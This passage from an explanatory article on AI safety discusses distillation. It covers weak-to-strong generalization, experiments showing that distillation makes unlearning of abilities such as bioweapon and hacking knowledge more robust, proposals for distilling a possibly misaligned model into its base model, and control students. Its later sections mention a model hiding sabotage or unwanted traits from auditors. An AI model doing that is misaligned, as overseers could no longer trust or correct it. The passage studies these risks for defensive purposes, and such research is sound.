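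These gains bear on iterated amplification only where the student already knows the task better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues think the weak labels mostly draw out knowledge the student gained in pre-training. Pre-training teaches a lot about chess and language, but there is less reason to expect it to teach the caution of one particular overseer. Where it doesn't, a student that departs from its supervisor has no better knowledge to rely on. Burns and colleagues also warn that future models may represent human behavior very well, which would make people's mistakes easier to copy than a small model's.

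### Leaving hidden abilities behind

Imperfect copying can also remove unwanted abilities. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" a dangerous ability, such as knowledge useful for building weapons. The usual methods only hide the ability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that whether a hidden ability survives distillation depends on the student's starting weights.

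"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" describes an experiment with two small language models of the same design, one trained on English and Korean and the other on English alone. The researchers then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs, on Korean text as well as English, until the KL divergence was close to zero. By that measure it was a nearly perfect copy of a model that had never learned Korean. When they fine-tuned it on Korean, it recovered the language much faster than the English-only model could learn it. A randomly initialized student that matched the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. A second experiment, in which the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, showed the same pattern.

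A developer doesn't normally have a model that never learned the unwanted ability, so Lee and colleagues used standard unlearning methods to suppress it and distilled the result into a fresh network. That network resisted relearning the ability far better than the suppressed model did. Its resistance depended on how well the suppression had worked. In arithmetic, the best of the three methods left a model with 80% accuracy on the skills it should keep and 1.3% on those it should lose. The weakest left a model with 62% and 6.8%, and the student distilled from that model was less resistant.

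Training from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The student's starting weights were

(1 − α) × suppressed weights + α · β × random noise

where β scales the noise. Stanton and colleagues blended weights in a similar way to bring students nearer to their teacher, and here the aim is to move them away. Larger values of α made the ability harder to recover but took more training to repair. In the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation.

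The benefit was less clear in a more realistic test. Lee and colleagues used the method to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and hacking from Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights. The model relearned this knowledge more slowly, but it lost 4.88% on a test of general knowledge, and other methods offered similar trade-offs. The researchers blame too little distillation data. The copying was also imperfect in the smaller experiments, where they stopped once the student regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills to keep.

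The method removes abilities that a teacher has but doesn't show. It can't remove unwanted behavior that appears in the teacher's answers, and someone has to know which ability to suppress.

### Choices for a developer

A student that starts from the previous round's weights will probably copy its teacher more closely and cost less to train, but it is also more likely to keep the teacher's hidden abilities and accidental preferences. A student with fresh or unrelated weights is more likely to lose them, along with some of what the developer wanted to keep. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* proposes a middle course for a powerful model that may have become misaligned during reinforcement learning. Developers would distill it into its own base model, from before that training, using answers they have chosen and checked.

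Distilling a model into the base model it came from is inexpensive, and Redwood Research considers such methods mildly to moderately promising. But a base model is also the student most likely to pick up its descendant's hidden traits. Redwood Research notes a similar risk, that the teacher's answers may carry enough information for training to rebuild its internal structure, including its problems. A developer could distill the teacher into both the base model and an unrelated model, then compare the two students' behavior. A trait that appeared only in the base model would suggest that shared origins caused the transfer.

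On-policy training, which corrects the student on text it wrote itself, would show it how the overseer recovers from the student's own mistakes. A person has no next-token probabilities, but the model that imitates the person does, so that model could read the subanswers and score each word of the student's answer. This seems workable, though Christiano and colleagues didn't try it. Reverse KL, the usual loss for on-policy training, tends to narrow a student onto its teacher's most likely answers, so a developer who wants to preserve the teacher's uncertainty has a reason to use forward KL on the student's text.

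**Auditing the teacher's errors.** The amplified system's errors become training data, and Mason-Williams and colleagues found that students can gain more agreement with a teacher's errors than with its correct answers. Amplification may have an advantage here because the amplified system reaches its answers through explicit subquestions and subanswers. Christiano and colleagues' training process records those steps only for the questions that the person works on, and keeps just the question and final answer for the examples that train the model. If a developer also kept the steps for the training examples, they could trace a bad answer to the step that caused it before training on it. The Gemini experiments suggest replacing bad answers instead of deleting them.

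Some sabotage might be too subtle for an auditor to catch. Redwood Research suggests asking the student about its training examples partway through training. At some point the student may understand enough to recognize sabotage but not yet have learned to hide it. Developers could lengthen that period by training on the most suspicious examples last. This method is still a proposal, and it would help only if the bad examples are the sole source of the problem.

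**Control students.** To estimate how much of a property survives a round, a developer needs to know how much of it the student would have had anyway. Suppose the amplified system refers 90 of 100 dangerous requests to a person, and its student refers 84. A control student, trained on answers from a similar system without the extra caution, refers 60. The extra caution added 30 referrals, and the student kept 24 of them, or 80%. Dividing 84 by 90 would overstate retention at 93%.

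The two figures give different forecasts. If each of ten rounds lost 7% of all referrals, 45 in 100 would remain. If each round instead lost a fifth of the added caution, and each new student still made the control's 60 referrals, about 63 would remain. The second forecast cannot fall below 60, but nearly all of the overseer's contribution would be gone after ten rounds. Training the control takes one extra run, and repeating the measurement after the second round would show whether the loss stays constant.
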